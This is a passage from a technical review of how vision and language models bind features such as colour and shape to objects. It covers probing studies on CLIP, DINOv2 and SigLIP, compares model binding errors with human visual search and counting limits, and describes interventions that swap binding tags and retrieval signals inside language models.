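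The same analysis suggests why the encoders fail to agree. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vector from labels for the features of its two objects, and tested them on combinations of features absent from training. The predicted vectors usually had the right features but rarely the right objects, with accuracy never above 20% for images. CLIP seems to give each combination a vector that is at least partly its own, rather than building it from the features by a simple rule. Without a shared rule, little would make the two encoders agree on combinations that are rare in their training data. This would also explain why further training and LABCLIP both failed on the combinations that Lewis and colleagues withheld.

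CLIP's pooled vectors therefore partly encode combinations of features, and a dictionary trained on them might have some entries, such as "red cube", that keep the color paired with the shape.

Using a single vector does not make this arrangement inevitable. Uselis and colleagues trained small models with CLIP's design from scratch on artificial scenes made of tokens, and varied how many of the possible objects appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed about half of them in training before they could reliably bind the features of unseen ones. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the models that succeeded, a simple formula that multiplied feature vectors predicted the scene vectors well, but it recovered almost no objects from CLIP.

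### Measuring binding in crowded images

Images with two objects are a mild test of binding, so Huang and colleagues used images with 18 to probe DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. For each image in their ColorShape dataset, they chose six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations, and placed those objects at random without overlap. The sets of colours and shapes in the test images never appeared as a set in training, so a probe could not succeed by memorising which sets went with which objects.

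Each possible object had its own probe, which predicted from the pooled vector whether that object was present. Because the objects in a scene are not independent, each probe was also given the correct answers for the objects earlier in a fixed order. Three kinds of probe used the pooled vector. The linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, the quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of entries, and the deep probe is a four-layer neural network. Another probe, with an attention step, used the patch tokens.

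| Probe and source | Information about objects (of 39.9 bits) | Beyond which features are present (of 32.9 bits) | Share of the 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, pooled vector | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, pooled vector | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Deep, pooled vector | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| Attention, patch tokens | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The third column gives the conditional binding information. On these figures a linear probe recovers almost none of it from the pooled vector.

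The 0.8% figure depends on how Huang and colleagues do the subtraction. For all three probes of the pooled vector, they subtract the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe can read. A linear probe can read only about 2.6 bits. Subtracting that instead raises the linear figure to about 3.1 bits, or 9%. The first calculation measures what a linear probe adds to the features a quadratic probe can read, while the second compares linear reading of objects with linear reading of features. Either way, at least 90% of the uncertainty about objects remains.

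### Why a quadratic probe does better

The quadratic probe scores each object as

$$\ell(x) = x^\top W x + b$$

where $x$ is the pooled vector joined to the labels of the earlier objects. To see what kind of products mattered, Huang and colleagues trained a restricted version in which $W$ splits into a part for the colour and a part for the shape. For the red square, the score becomes

$$\ell(x) = (U_{\text{red}}\,x)\cdot(V_{\text{square}}\,x) + b$$

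The matrix $U_{\text{red}}$ is the same for every red object, and $V_{\text{square}}$ is the same for every square. Each projects the vector into a smaller space, and the score is high when the two projections agree.

To see how such a product can detect binding, suppose the pooled vector stores each object's location twice, once under its colour and once under its shape. If the square is red, the projections for "red" and "square" both give the square's location, and their product is large. If the square is blue and the circle is red, the projection for "red" gives the circle's location, and the product is small. A linear probe cannot make this comparison, because the location at which the two should match changes from image to image. Nobody has shown that DINOv2 stores locations this way, but any scheme that marks an object's colour and shape with matching patterns would also let the product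 detect binding.

The restricted probe had a sixth of the parameters and lost only 2.4 bits. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the pooled vector encodes objects conjunctively. The encoding cannot be mainly conjunctive in the plainest sense, where "red square" has a clear direction of its own, because a linear probe would have found that direction. The shared matrices' success instead suggests a rule that works across objects with the same colour or shape. Uselis and colleagues found no such rule when they tried to predict scene vectors for new combinations. The results are compatible, because every combination of colour and shape could appear in Huang and colleagues' training images. A direct test would be to withhold the red square from training and then build its probe from the matrices for "red" and "square".

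The quadratic probe's advantage over the linear probe is some evidence that the pooled vector stores pairings as well as feature counts. More reds and more squares each make a red square more likely, so a linear probe could have used the counts if the vector stored them linearly. Most of what the quadratic probe adds must therefore be pairings or nonlinearly stored counts. A linear probe cannot fully read even the presence of a feature from this vector, so counts, some of them stored nonlinearly, could still account for everything the probes recovered.

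CLIP does no worse than DINOv2 on most of Huang and colleagues' other datasets, for which they joined the pooled vector to the average of the patch tokens. On a ColorShape dataset with seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP resolved 47.7% of the uncertainty left by the feature code and DINOv2 resolved 41.8%. On CLEVR, the figures were 68.1% and 61.0%. A version of CLIP that takes larger images reached 56.4% on ColorShape, so part of the shortfall comes from resolution. Occlusion also matters. DINOv2's figure on a simpler CLEVR dataset rose from 45.0% to 58.7% as the camera moved from a low angle, where objects hid one another, to a high one. On photographs, CLIP resolved between 40% and 46% at the lower resolution, but that calculation assumes that objects occur independently, which is seldom true of real scenes. None of these figures separates pairings from counts.

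### Do the linear results conflict?

Koishigarina and colleagues used a linear probe on a pooled vector to identify an object's colour with 96% accuracy. Huang and colleagues found almost no conditional binding information that a linear probe could read, and they criticise earlier work on CLIP for relying on linear probes. The two papers seem to disagree about whether binding is linear, but they differ in the model, the number of objects and the probe's task. The number of objects is the most likely explanation for the apparent disagreement.

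The choice of model probably matters less than the number of objects, since linear probes also work on DINOv2 when there are only two objects. When Uselis and colleagues replaced DINOv2's scene vectors with sums of object vectors, linear probes still identified the objects in 96% to 98% of scenes. Even in Koishigarina and colleagues' own data, linear probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% as the number of objects in a CLEVR image rose from two to ten, though it stayed above 80% for captions. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that separate words keep the objects in a caption apart, whereas an image encoder has to disentangle them.

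If a scene's vector were an exact sum of object vectors, and the 64 possible object vectors were linearly independent, a linear probe could recover every object, however many there were. But Uselis and colleagues tested scenes with only two or three objects, and even there the sum was approximate. In a crowded scene, the errors may grow until they hide the small part of each object's vector that identifies its combination of features. The individual features are easier to recover because they account for much more of the variance.

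The probes also have different tasks. Koishigarina and colleagues' probe for cubes is given only scenes that contain a cube and predicts its colour. Huang and colleagues' probes predict whether each possible object is present, and the score penalises misplaced confidence as well as error. So the two results are consistent, but the explanation is still an inference. Confirming it would require running the same linear probe on the same model while increasing the number of objects from two to 18 and holding feature counts fixed.

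Whether a feature list is adequate depends on the scene. In the 18-object images, if one accepts Huang and colleagues' subtraction, a list of linear features captures nearly everything about the objects that a linear probe can recover from DINOv2's pooled vector. A defender of the reply can fairly cite this result. In two-object images, however, the same kind of list omits a pairing that a linear probe recovers almost every time. This is awkward for the defender, because one would most expect a short list to be adequate for simple scenes.

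### What the patch tokens keep

The attention probe that recovered 94.1% uses the patch tokens from the last layer of the same network. For each possible object, it learns a query vector and takes its dot product with every patch token. It converts these products into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the tokens. A quadratic readout then classifies the object as present or absent. When the image contained the object, the largest weight almost always fell on one of the object's patches.

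The objects in ColorShape do not overlap, so a separate feature list for each token could preserve the pairings by location alone. The 94.1% figure is therefore evidence only against the claim that a single feature list for the whole image fully describes the patch tokens.

Location alone is less helpful when an object covers many patches, or when its colour is clear in one patch and its shape in another. Something then has to show that the patches belong together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used quadratic probes to read from patch tokens whether two patches belong to the same object. According to Uselis and colleagues, the study found that vision models develop binding at the level of patches. Huang and colleagues note that the method assumes each patch belongs to a single, well-isolated object. A separate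 feature list for each token would omit the same-object relation unless both tokens carried some matching mark that the dictionary picked up.

The newest evidence on pooling comes from *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (August 2026). The paper uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and keeps its image encoder fixed while changing only how a probe reads it. In the main task, an image contains one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target is a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the probe must identify which of the six combinations it is. Other objects share the target's colour or its shape, but never both.

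Each test image has a partner in which the target has swapped colour, shape or both with another object. A probe gets a pair right only if it is right about both images. Probes using the pooled vector or an unweighted average of the patch tokens got at most 3.5% of the pairs right, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A "foveated" probe, which uses one learned query to weight the patches before averaging them, got 93.5%. A probe given the target's true position got 99.3%.

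Much of the difference comes from averaging. If an edit changes $M$ of an image's $N$ patch tokens, the plain average moves by only $M/N$ of the mean change in those tokens. The target here is 14 pixels high in an image 384 pixels wide, so it covers little more than a thousandth of the area, and every other object also contributes to the average. The pooled vector and the plain average varied 7 to 15 times as much when irrelevant objects changed as when the target changed. The ratio was about 0.3 for the foveated probe.

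This is stronger evidence than the ColorShape results that the patch tokens contain pairings, because the swapped pairs rule out counting. It is weaker evidence on whether pooling destroys binding in particular, because a pooled vector may lose small objects altogether, including their colour and shape. A version of the task with only black shapes supports this reading. The probe had no colours to bind and only had to tell a circle from a triangle, but the pooled readouts still scored about 35 points below the foveated one.

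The advantage also shrinks in photographs, where the probe had to answer two questions about the same picture, such as the colour of the animal above and the colour of the animal below. With a query derived from the question, the foveated probe got both right 17% of the time, compared with about 4% for the pooled readouts and 33% for a probe that was given the target's position. The patch tokens clearly hold more information than can be read from the pooled vector, but even the probe given the position fell well short of the near-perfect recovery in artificial scenes.

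### What the probes leave open

All of these results concern what someone can decode. Uselis and colleagues also applied their linear probes to untrained encoders with random parameters, and the probes identified the objects in 71% of image scenes and 60% of captions. An untrained network has not learned to use the pairing, but its vectors contain it because the input does and random processing does not destroy it. The probes did much better on CLIP, at 96% for images and 100% for captions, but much of what they can read was there before any training.

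The same caution applies to LABCLIP. It shows that a small addition to CLIP can exploit the pairing, but that addition is not part of CLIP. If a description only has to capture what CLIP uses to score captions, a whole-scene set of features is fairly accurate in the artificial two-object tests, where the score was right between 50% and 58% of the time. This is the strongest support these models give the reply, and it covers only one output of one network. The same description would be inaccurate if it had to capture what CLIP's vectors encode.

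Encoders such as CLIP's are also used in vision-language models, which usually pass the patch tokens to a language model. These models therefore receive most of the binding information that the pooled vector loses and the caption score does not use. If such a model still attaches a colour to the wrong shape, the correct binding was probably available to it, and only an intervention inside the model can show what happened to that information.

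## Object-number limits in vision-language models and the comparison with human vision

Vision-language models confuse objects more often as the number of objects grows, even though they usually receive the patch tokens. People also make such errors when hurried, but with more time they can usually work out which colour goes with which shape. Human errors can therefore help test how much a binding error reveals about what an observer represents.

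### Human vision at a glance

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must attend to each item in turn whenever only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, distinguishes the items. On this theory, the visual system registers single features across the whole scene at once, and attention to a location then joins the features there into an object.

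Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which a participant looks for a target among distractors. If the target has a unique colour, extra distractors hardly slow people down. If it shares its colour with some distractors and its shape with others, the search takes longer with every item added, as expected if people check the items one by one and stop when they find the target. Such a search through $n$ items takes $(n+1)/2$ checks on average when the target is present and $n$ when it is absent, so an extra item should add about twice as much time on trials without a target.

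Later research complicated this account by showing that search times form a continuum instead of two distinct groups. A steady rise in search time as items are added does not prove that people check them one at a time, because a parallel process could slow down too. Kristjánsson (2020), reviewing the theory's history, describes it as "sometimes supported, and sometimes corrected" but still remarkably influential.

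The theory also predicts illusory conjunctions, which Treisman and Schmidt described in 1982. A person with too much to attend to knows the features in a picture but is uncertain how they are grouped, which is roughly the state a feature list describes, but the same person is not in that state when looking at the picture with full attention.

People can also judge the number of objects at a glance only when there are few, an ability psychologists call subitizing. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen (2021) put the limit at three or four, below the estimate of about six from a 1940s experiment. People answer quickly and nearly always correctly up to the limit, but with more objects they slow down and make more mistakes unless they can count. Memory for briefly shown coloured squares similarly becomes less accurate when there are more than three or four.

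### Visual search

Campbell and colleagues gave versions of these tasks to four commercial models from 2024. The search images contained between 4 and 50 distractors. In the easy version, only the target had its colour, as with a green circle among red circles. All four models were right every time, regardless of the number of distractors. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was also perfect in a control task where the colours changed from trial to trial and the model had to say whether any shape differed in colour from the rest.

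In the harder version, such as the search for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, the models were about 90% accurate with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number grew. Results were similar for flat shapes and three-dimensional scenes. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the number of objects is not a problem in itself, since 50 distractors did not reduce accuracy when the target's colour was unique.

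A single set of features for the whole scene predicts the perfect scores in the easy version, because the set includes "green" only when the target is present. In the harder version, it predicts a score of 50%. The models scored well above that, at 90% with five objects, although they could have done so by comparing feature counts.

Image resolution is another possible explanation for the decline. In both easy tasks, the target differed from the distractors only in colour. The hard tasks required the models to tell an L from a T or a sphere from a cube, which may have been more difficult in a crowded image. A model that identified every colour but only some of the shapes would produce the same results without attaching any colour to the wrong shape. The missing control is a search for a unique shape, such as one L among Ts of the same colour. If accuracy stayed perfect with 50 distractors,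 resolution would be an unlikely cause.

### Counting

For the counting task, Campbell and colleagues used images with 1 to 20 objects and instructed the models to describe each object before giving the total. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six onward. Four text-to-image models, which generate pictures from descriptions, showed much the same pattern when asked for one to ten examples of various foods and animals. Human raters counted what appeared in the pictures.

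They find it striking that both kinds of model fall within the human limit, which they put at four to six objects. The match suggests a shared cause but does not establish one. Poor resolution cannot be the whole explanation, since a text-to-image model does not have to read an image. However, both kinds of model learn from captioned pictures, and captions may seldom give an exact number for a large group, which could produce a similar limit in both.

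The effect of variety is more informative. The objects in an image either had the same colour and shape, differed only in colour, differed only in shape, or differed in both. The models counted best when the objects differed in both and worst when they were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects, which they say draw on the same representational resources.

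Misbinding in the usual sense cannot occur among identical objects, though. If an image contains seven red squares, swapping the colours of any two leaves the image unchanged. A model that counts six has failed to keep the squares apart, perhaps by missing one or by losing track of which it has already counted. One could call this a failure to bind each square to its location, but it is not evidence that the model fails to bind colours to shapes.

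If a model stored only one set of features for the whole scene, identical objects would also be the hardest to count. Seven objects in seven colours would put seven colours in the set, so counting the colours would give the number of objects. Two, seven or twenty red squares would all put only "red" and "square" in it. A whole-scene set therefore predicts the direction of the effect without interference. But it also predicts that a model could not tell two red squares from five, and the models were very accurate with small numbers. They must have had some record of how many objects there were, either as a count or as separate objects.

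### Crowded scenes and feature triplets

In the description task, the models named the colour and shape of every object in an image, choosing from a list of possible shapes and colours. The flat images contained 10 to 15 objects and the three-dimensional ones 8 to 12. Campbell and colleagues expected more errors in scenes with many "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature.

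Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that attaches yellow to the X will report a yellow X, which is not in the image. The feature counts are two greens, one yellow, one X and two triangles. Those counts fit just two scenes, the real one and one with a yellow X and two green triangles. A list of feature counts therefore allows this illusory conjunction.

As expected, the models made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets. The same was true of the text-to-image models drawing scenes from descriptions. Errors also rose with the number of objects.

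A feature list does not predict this result, although it looks like good evidence for the reply. Triplets arise when objects share features, but a list is most ambiguous when they share none. If 12 objects have 12 different colours and 12 different shapes, there are no triplets, but the colours and shapes could be paired in $12!$ ways, or about 479 million. Now suppose that the 12 objects are all the combinations of three colours and four shapes. Each object has the same colour as three others and the same shape as two, so it is the middle member of $3 \times 2 = 6$ triplets, and the scene contains 72 triplets in total. But anyone who knows that the scene has 12 different objects in three colours and four shapes can work out what they all are.

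In the small example, a person who pairs the colours and shapes of the green X, green triangle and yellow triangle at random gets the whole scene right two times in three. With three objects that share no colour or shape, the chance is one in six. So if the models had been guessing from feature counts, triplets like this one should have tended to make the task easier.

The result fits better with a model that looks up objects by their features or locations and sometimes retrieves a similar one. In the example, "the triangle" and "the green thing" each match two objects. To confuse two objects, such a model has to represent them separately, however imperfectly.

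The measure of error leaves some doubt about even this much. Campbell and colleagues scored each answer by its edit distance from the correct description, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Omitting an object or naming a colour that isn't in the image also raises that distance. They varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a scene contained, so scenes with many triplets would tend to have more objects that look alike. Some of the extra errors may be omissions of the sort that make identical objects hard to count. Counting wrongly combined features separately from omissions and invented features would show how much of the rise is misbinding.

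### Splitting the image

Campbell and colleagues also used a visual analogy task with 200 problems, each showing six coloured shapes arranged as one source pair and two target pairs. The models had to find the target pair with the same relations as the source pair. If the source objects had the same shape but different colours, for instance, the right answer was the target pair whose objects also matched in shape but not colour. The models saw the pairs either in one image or in three separate images. They also had to report the features of every object, report one feature of one object, and say whether the objects in a pair had the same colour or shape.

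| Model | Analogy | All features | One feature | Same or different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% / 99% | 85% / 100% | 95% / 98% | 80% / 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 86% / 94% | 88% / 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 92% / 99% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 81% / 83% | 84% / 89% |

Each cell gives accuracy with one image and then with three. Splitting the image raised accuracy wherever there was room for improvement. Campbell and colleagues take this as a sign that models may do poorly on visual analogies because they struggle with scenes of several objects, not because they can't reason about relations.

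That explanation fits GPT-4v, which reported every feature correctly for 85% of the single images and for all of the split ones. It doesn't fit Gemini, which reported all the features correctly in both conditions but scored 56% on the analogies, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini evidently matched the colours to the right objects and failed at a later step. If we had seen only its analogy score, we might have mistaken that failure for a binding error.

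Splitting the image into three reduces the number of objects that can interfere with one another, but it may also give the model more patch tokens per object, depending on how the model prepares its images. The extra tokens would help with fine detail. An experimenter could test for this effect by enlarging the single image until each object had as many patches as in the split version.

The high scores on single images matter more to the reply than the improvement does. To report all the features, a model had to assign a colour and a shape to each of six positions. Knowing how many times each feature appeared would help little with this. Even if the six objects had only three colours, each used twice, someone who knew only that and guessed would place all the colours correctly once in 90 attempts on average, and would still have to place the shapes. GPT-4v got everything right 85% of the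 time, and it was the weakest of the four models on this task.

The model wrote these lists one object at a time and could have used the image again for each entry, so they do not show how much it can bind at once. The question about one feature required a one-word answer, which left no room for intermediate writing. GPT-4o and Gemini did worse on it than when listing everything, which suggests that writing the answer out may have helped them. But their scores of 86% and 81% are still far above the one in three they would get by guessing from feature counts, given three colours used twice each.

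Both questions identify an object by its position, so they test whether the model can connect a feature with a place. A model that can connect a colour and a shape with the same place has what it needs to pair them. A description of the model's state that left out the places would omit information the model used to answer.

### From errors to a compositional code

Campbell and colleagues infer from the errors that the models use compositional codes, since objects represented in a conjunctive code would not interfere with one another. On this view, the shared features that cause the errors also help a model generalise.

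The argument relies on the theory that Frankland, Webb and Cohen developed to explain human limits. In their model, people learn codes for colours, locations and other features slowly and reuse them everywhere. A separate set of weights changes quickly to record how the features go together in the current scene. For elements $i$ and $j$ of the code, the weight is

$$\theta_{ij} = \langle x_i x_j \rangle - \langle x_i \rangle \langle x_j \rangle$$

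where $x_i$ is the activity of element $i$ and the angle brackets denote an average over the objects in the scene. The weight is positive if the two elements tend to be active for the same objects.

In the example of the square and the circle, let one element be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and another be $+1$ for square and $-1$ for circle. Each element averages zero over the two objects in either image, so the averages don't show which shape is red. The product of the two elements is $+1$ for both objects when the square is red and $-1$ for both when the circle is red, and the weight equals this product. The fast weight therefore adds the pairing to the feature list that the slow codes supply.

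To recall the colour at some location, the model activates the code for that location and lets the other elements adjust until they settle. All the objects in the scene are stored in the same weights, so they begin to interfere with one another as more are added. Frankland and colleagues found that recall of colours became unreliable between three and four objects, much as it does in people, although they had not fitted the model to the human data. A code with 256 two-valued elements can distinguish more than $10^{77}$ states, but they estimate that the network can hold only about 16 of them at once.

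In this theory, the scarce resource is storage for bindings. In a revised draft, Frankland, Webb and colleagues describe the representation of a display as a set of associations, one for each object. The theory uses these associations to explain the errors, and a feature list would leave them out. Someone who accepts the theory as an account of vision-language models should therefore expect a list without groupings to be incomplete. The theory doesn't cover where a transformer would store the associations. A transformer's learned weights stay fixed while it processes an image, so the associations would have to be in its activations, including the attention patterns that control how information moves between tokens.

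Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, derive a similar limit mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, two items count as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other and as completely different otherwise. The observer sees $n$ items, receives a copy of one of them and has to say which it was. If $b$ is the chance that another item falls within the distance, the observer chooses at random between the correct item and however many of the other $n-1$ items seem just as similar. The average chance of choosing correctly is

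$$p_I = \frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb}$$

With $b = 0.1$, this gives an accuracy of 95% for two items, 82% for five, 65% for ten and 44% for twenty. For large $n$, accuracy is close to $1/(nb)$, so doubling the number of items roughly halves it. A smaller $b$ would reduce the confusion, but it would also make the observer worse at judging which of several items is most like a new one. For two items, the observer is best at this when $b$ is one half, and even then has only a 75% chance of identifying the right item.

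Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this is why large models struggle with many objects. In their experiments, vision-language models had to identify which of four shapes was nearest to a cross, and accuracy fell once the cross was far enough away. This supports the part of the theory that says similarity has a limited range, but it does not test the predicted decline with $n$.

The derivation also weakens the inference to compositional codes, because Nurisso and colleagues' model assumes non-compositional representations. Each item has a single representation with no separate parts for colour and shape, and performance still collapses as items are added. The limit requires only that similar items have overlapping representations, so Campbell and colleagues' argument rules out a conjunctive code only if the elements for different combinations do not overlap.

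Reports of combinations that are not in the image are better evidence for a compositional code than the decline in accuracy as objects are added. In the model of Nurisso and colleagues, the observer can pick the wrong item but always picks one that was in the image. Reporting a yellow X when the image contains a green X and a yellow triangle suggests that colour and shape can be recombined. It is therefore plausible that vision-language models reuse features, but that conclusion depends on errors of this kind.

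### How similar are the representations?

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* tests the conclusion inside a model. The experimenters showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct images of a single letter (L, T, H or E) in one of four colours. For each of the 16 letter-colour combinations, they placed the letter at 81 positions and averaged the vectors for the patches containing it. They then measured how similar the 16 averages were to one another.

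In a compositional code, a red L should be moderately similar to a red T and to a blue L, and less similar to a blue T. In a conjunctive code, it should resemble only itself. Across all the pairs, the measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The compositional pattern also fitted better in two other models, LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 versus 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 versus 0.46).

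The figure of 0.63 need not indicate a substantial conjunctive component, since the two patterns are themselves correlated. Every combination is identical to itself in both. Suppose the compositional pattern assigns a similarity of 1 to identical combinations, 0.5 to those that share one feature and 0 to the rest. Its correlation with the conjunctive pattern over the whole 16-by-16 table is then 0.63. A perfectly compositional code would therefore score 1 on the compositional pattern and 0.63 on the conjunctive one, and Qwen's result is close to that.

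This is more direct evidence for shared features than the errors are. It has little bearing on whether the bindings are missing, because an image with one letter has no other object to confuse it with. Averaging over 81 positions also removes most of a vector's information about location, which a model might use to keep objects apart. A small component of the vector can also encode which features go together, as Uselis and colleagues found in CLIP, while barely affecting overall similarity.

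*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* also examines where Qwen attends during a search. Each image contained one target, 16 or 17 distractors that shared its colour, about as many that shared its shape and about as many that shared neither. On average, the model attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared neither. The paper presents this as confirmation that misdirected attention causes the errors. Training the model to point to objects one at a time reduced its attention to distractors.

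Attention to similar distractors is not a fault in itself, though, because an efficient search for a green T should concentrate on green things and on Ts. Some later theories of human search assume that people use features to guide attention in this way. Showing that the model attends more to distractors on the trials it gets wrong would help link this attention pattern to the errors. Researchers could also redirect the model's attention during the search and see whether the errors disappear.

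If misdirected attention causes these errors, the correct pairing was available in the image tokens and the model read from the wrong ones. A separate feature list for each token would describe that situation accurately, but a single list for the whole image would not, because it has no separate locations to attend to.

### What a limit on number implies

A whole-scene set leaves the pairing of two objects just as undecided as the pairing of twenty. If a question about one object has two possible answers, and the feature list fits both, accuracy should be 50% at any number of objects. Suppose instead that a model can keep track of $k$ objects and guesses about the others. When an image contains $n$ objects, and $n$ is at least $k$, its accuracy on a randomly chosen one is

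$$a = \frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2n}$$

If $k$ is four, for example, accuracy would be 100% with four objects, 75% with eight and 60% with twenty. Accuracy would also start high and decline if the mechanism gradually became less precise, as in Frankland, Webb and Cohen's model. A model that does well with few objects and badly with many is therefore more likely to have a limited binding mechanism than none.

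The argument fails if feature counts can explain the early success, as they can in the search task. Its best support therefore comes from the analogy images, where a model cannot put six objects' features in the right places using counts alone. But those results do not include larger scenes, and no single experiment by Campbell and colleagues both controls for feature counts and tracks accuracy from two objects up to dozens. A swap test with a varying number of objects would do both.

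Human errors support the same conclusion. People who report an illusory conjunction under time pressure can correct it with a second look, so nobody concludes from the error that human vision lacks bindings. A list of features might describe what someone takes in from a brief glimpse of a crowded display, but it would poorly describe what the same person sees a few seconds later.

It is less clear how closely the models resemble hurried people. Campbell and colleagues compare them to people forced to answer quickly, but the prompts for search and counting told the models to describe every object first. The models could therefore have processed the objects serially, yet their accuracy still fell as the number of objects grew. They may have written about the objects one at a time without attending to each one separately. People who are allowed to count one by one don't have this trouble with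 large numbers, so the models' limits resemble human limits only when people have to hurry.

A defender of the reply can still argue that it holds for objects beyond the limit. If a model tracks four objects in a scene of fifty and guesses about the rest, a list without pairings omits no information the model has about the other 46. But the list would not show which four objects the model tracked, and those are the ones the model is most likely to describe correctly.

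## How language and vision-language models keep track of what belongs to what

Experimenters have tested whether models use the pairings in their vectors by intervening on several families of language and vision-language models. They changed a few internal vectors and, as predicted, this made the models attach a country to the wrong person, or a colour to the wrong shape. The models evidently look up which items belong together, and at least some of their binding errors arise when the lookup is imprecise.

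### Exchanging tags in a language model

Feng and Steinhardt tested their account of binding tags mainly in a version of LLaMA, an early open language model from Meta, with about 30 billion parameters. On their account, each person in their text about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand has a tag that matches the one on a country. When asked where Bob lives, the model uses Bob's tag to find the country with the matching tag, then answers Bangkok.

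The tags depend on a pair's place in the text and not on its content, so the same tag marks any country in the second sentence. Feng and Steinhardt used this fact to isolate the tags. They took the average vector for countries in the second sentence and subtracted the average for countries in the first. Over 500 samples the countries themselves cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two tags:

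$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Adding $\Delta_A$ to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand swaps their tags without changing the countries. Bob's tag now matches the one on France, so the model should place him in Paris. The same method works for the tags on the two people.

| Change to the tags | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
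| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The scores measure how often the model preferred the country given in the text. A model that had lost track of the pairings would score about 50%, so a score near zero means the model nearly always preferred the other country. Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original answers, because Alice and France then both carry the second pair's tags and still match. When Feng and Steinhardt used random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 97% or above.

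These edited runs are a problem for the reply from binding errors, according to which misbinding shows that a network has features without groupings. Here the model names a real country for the wrong person on almost every trial because it uses its tags, though someone who saw only one of these answers could not tell it from a guess.

Feng and Steinhardt also checked that the model relies on the tags rather than word position. They altered the signals that encode each token's position in a transformer, gradually moving the two people's vectors past each other, and the answers hardly changed. Tags also carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, they erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Adding tags from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, and adding tags from a task that lists all the entities before any attributes raised it to 87%, compared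 with 88% for tags from the original task. Tags from a task whose attributes span several tokens worked least well, raising accuracy to 47%.

Models do not always use this mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt describe one question-answering task in which the model uses a different method, which they call direct binding. Most of their texts were also very short, with only two or three pairs to keep apart.

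### Three ways of looking up an answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined much longer lists. They used nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Only two of the models did all ten tasks, and the other seven did two each.

They propose that a model can find an answer in three ways, and they designed pairs of texts that separate them. In one pair, each text is a list of people and what they love:

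| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without intervention, the model answers "tea" to the first question and "pie" to the second. The experimenters ran it on the second text and saved the final token's vector at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. They then inserted that vector into a run on the original text. The model's next output depends on what the vector contains.

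With positional retrieval, the vector records that the answer is in the second pair. The second pair in the original text is Joe and jam, so the model should answer "jam". With lexical retrieval, the vector records the word in the question, "Ann", and the model looks for what goes with Ann in the original text, which is ale. With reflexive retrieval, the vector holds a pointer to the answer's own token, "pie", and the model follows the pointer to "pie" in the original text.

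A language model needs the reflexive route because each token's vector can draw only on earlier tokens. If "Tim" comes before "tea", the vector for "tea" can include a copy of "Tim", but the vector for "Tim" cannot include "tea". When asked about Tim, the model can look up the copy stored with "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", it first has to get a pointer to Tim and then follow it.

A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would have the same effect in this experiment, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran another in which they changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they transferred the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they transferred it one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer. The earlier vector must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

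With 20 groups of items in the text, the positional signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. These detailed results come from the smallest Gemma model, and the other models showed a similar pattern. The lexical and reflexive signals had more influence in the middle. When the answer came first in its group, the model relied on the reflexive signal, and when it came last, mainly on the lexical one. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated.

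In an ordinary text, all three signals point to the same group, and only the transferred vector makes them conflict. A model could therefore answer questions about the middle of the list correctly even if its positional signal were poor, so the 20% figure does not measure the model's accuracy.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for the item in group $i$ is

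$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

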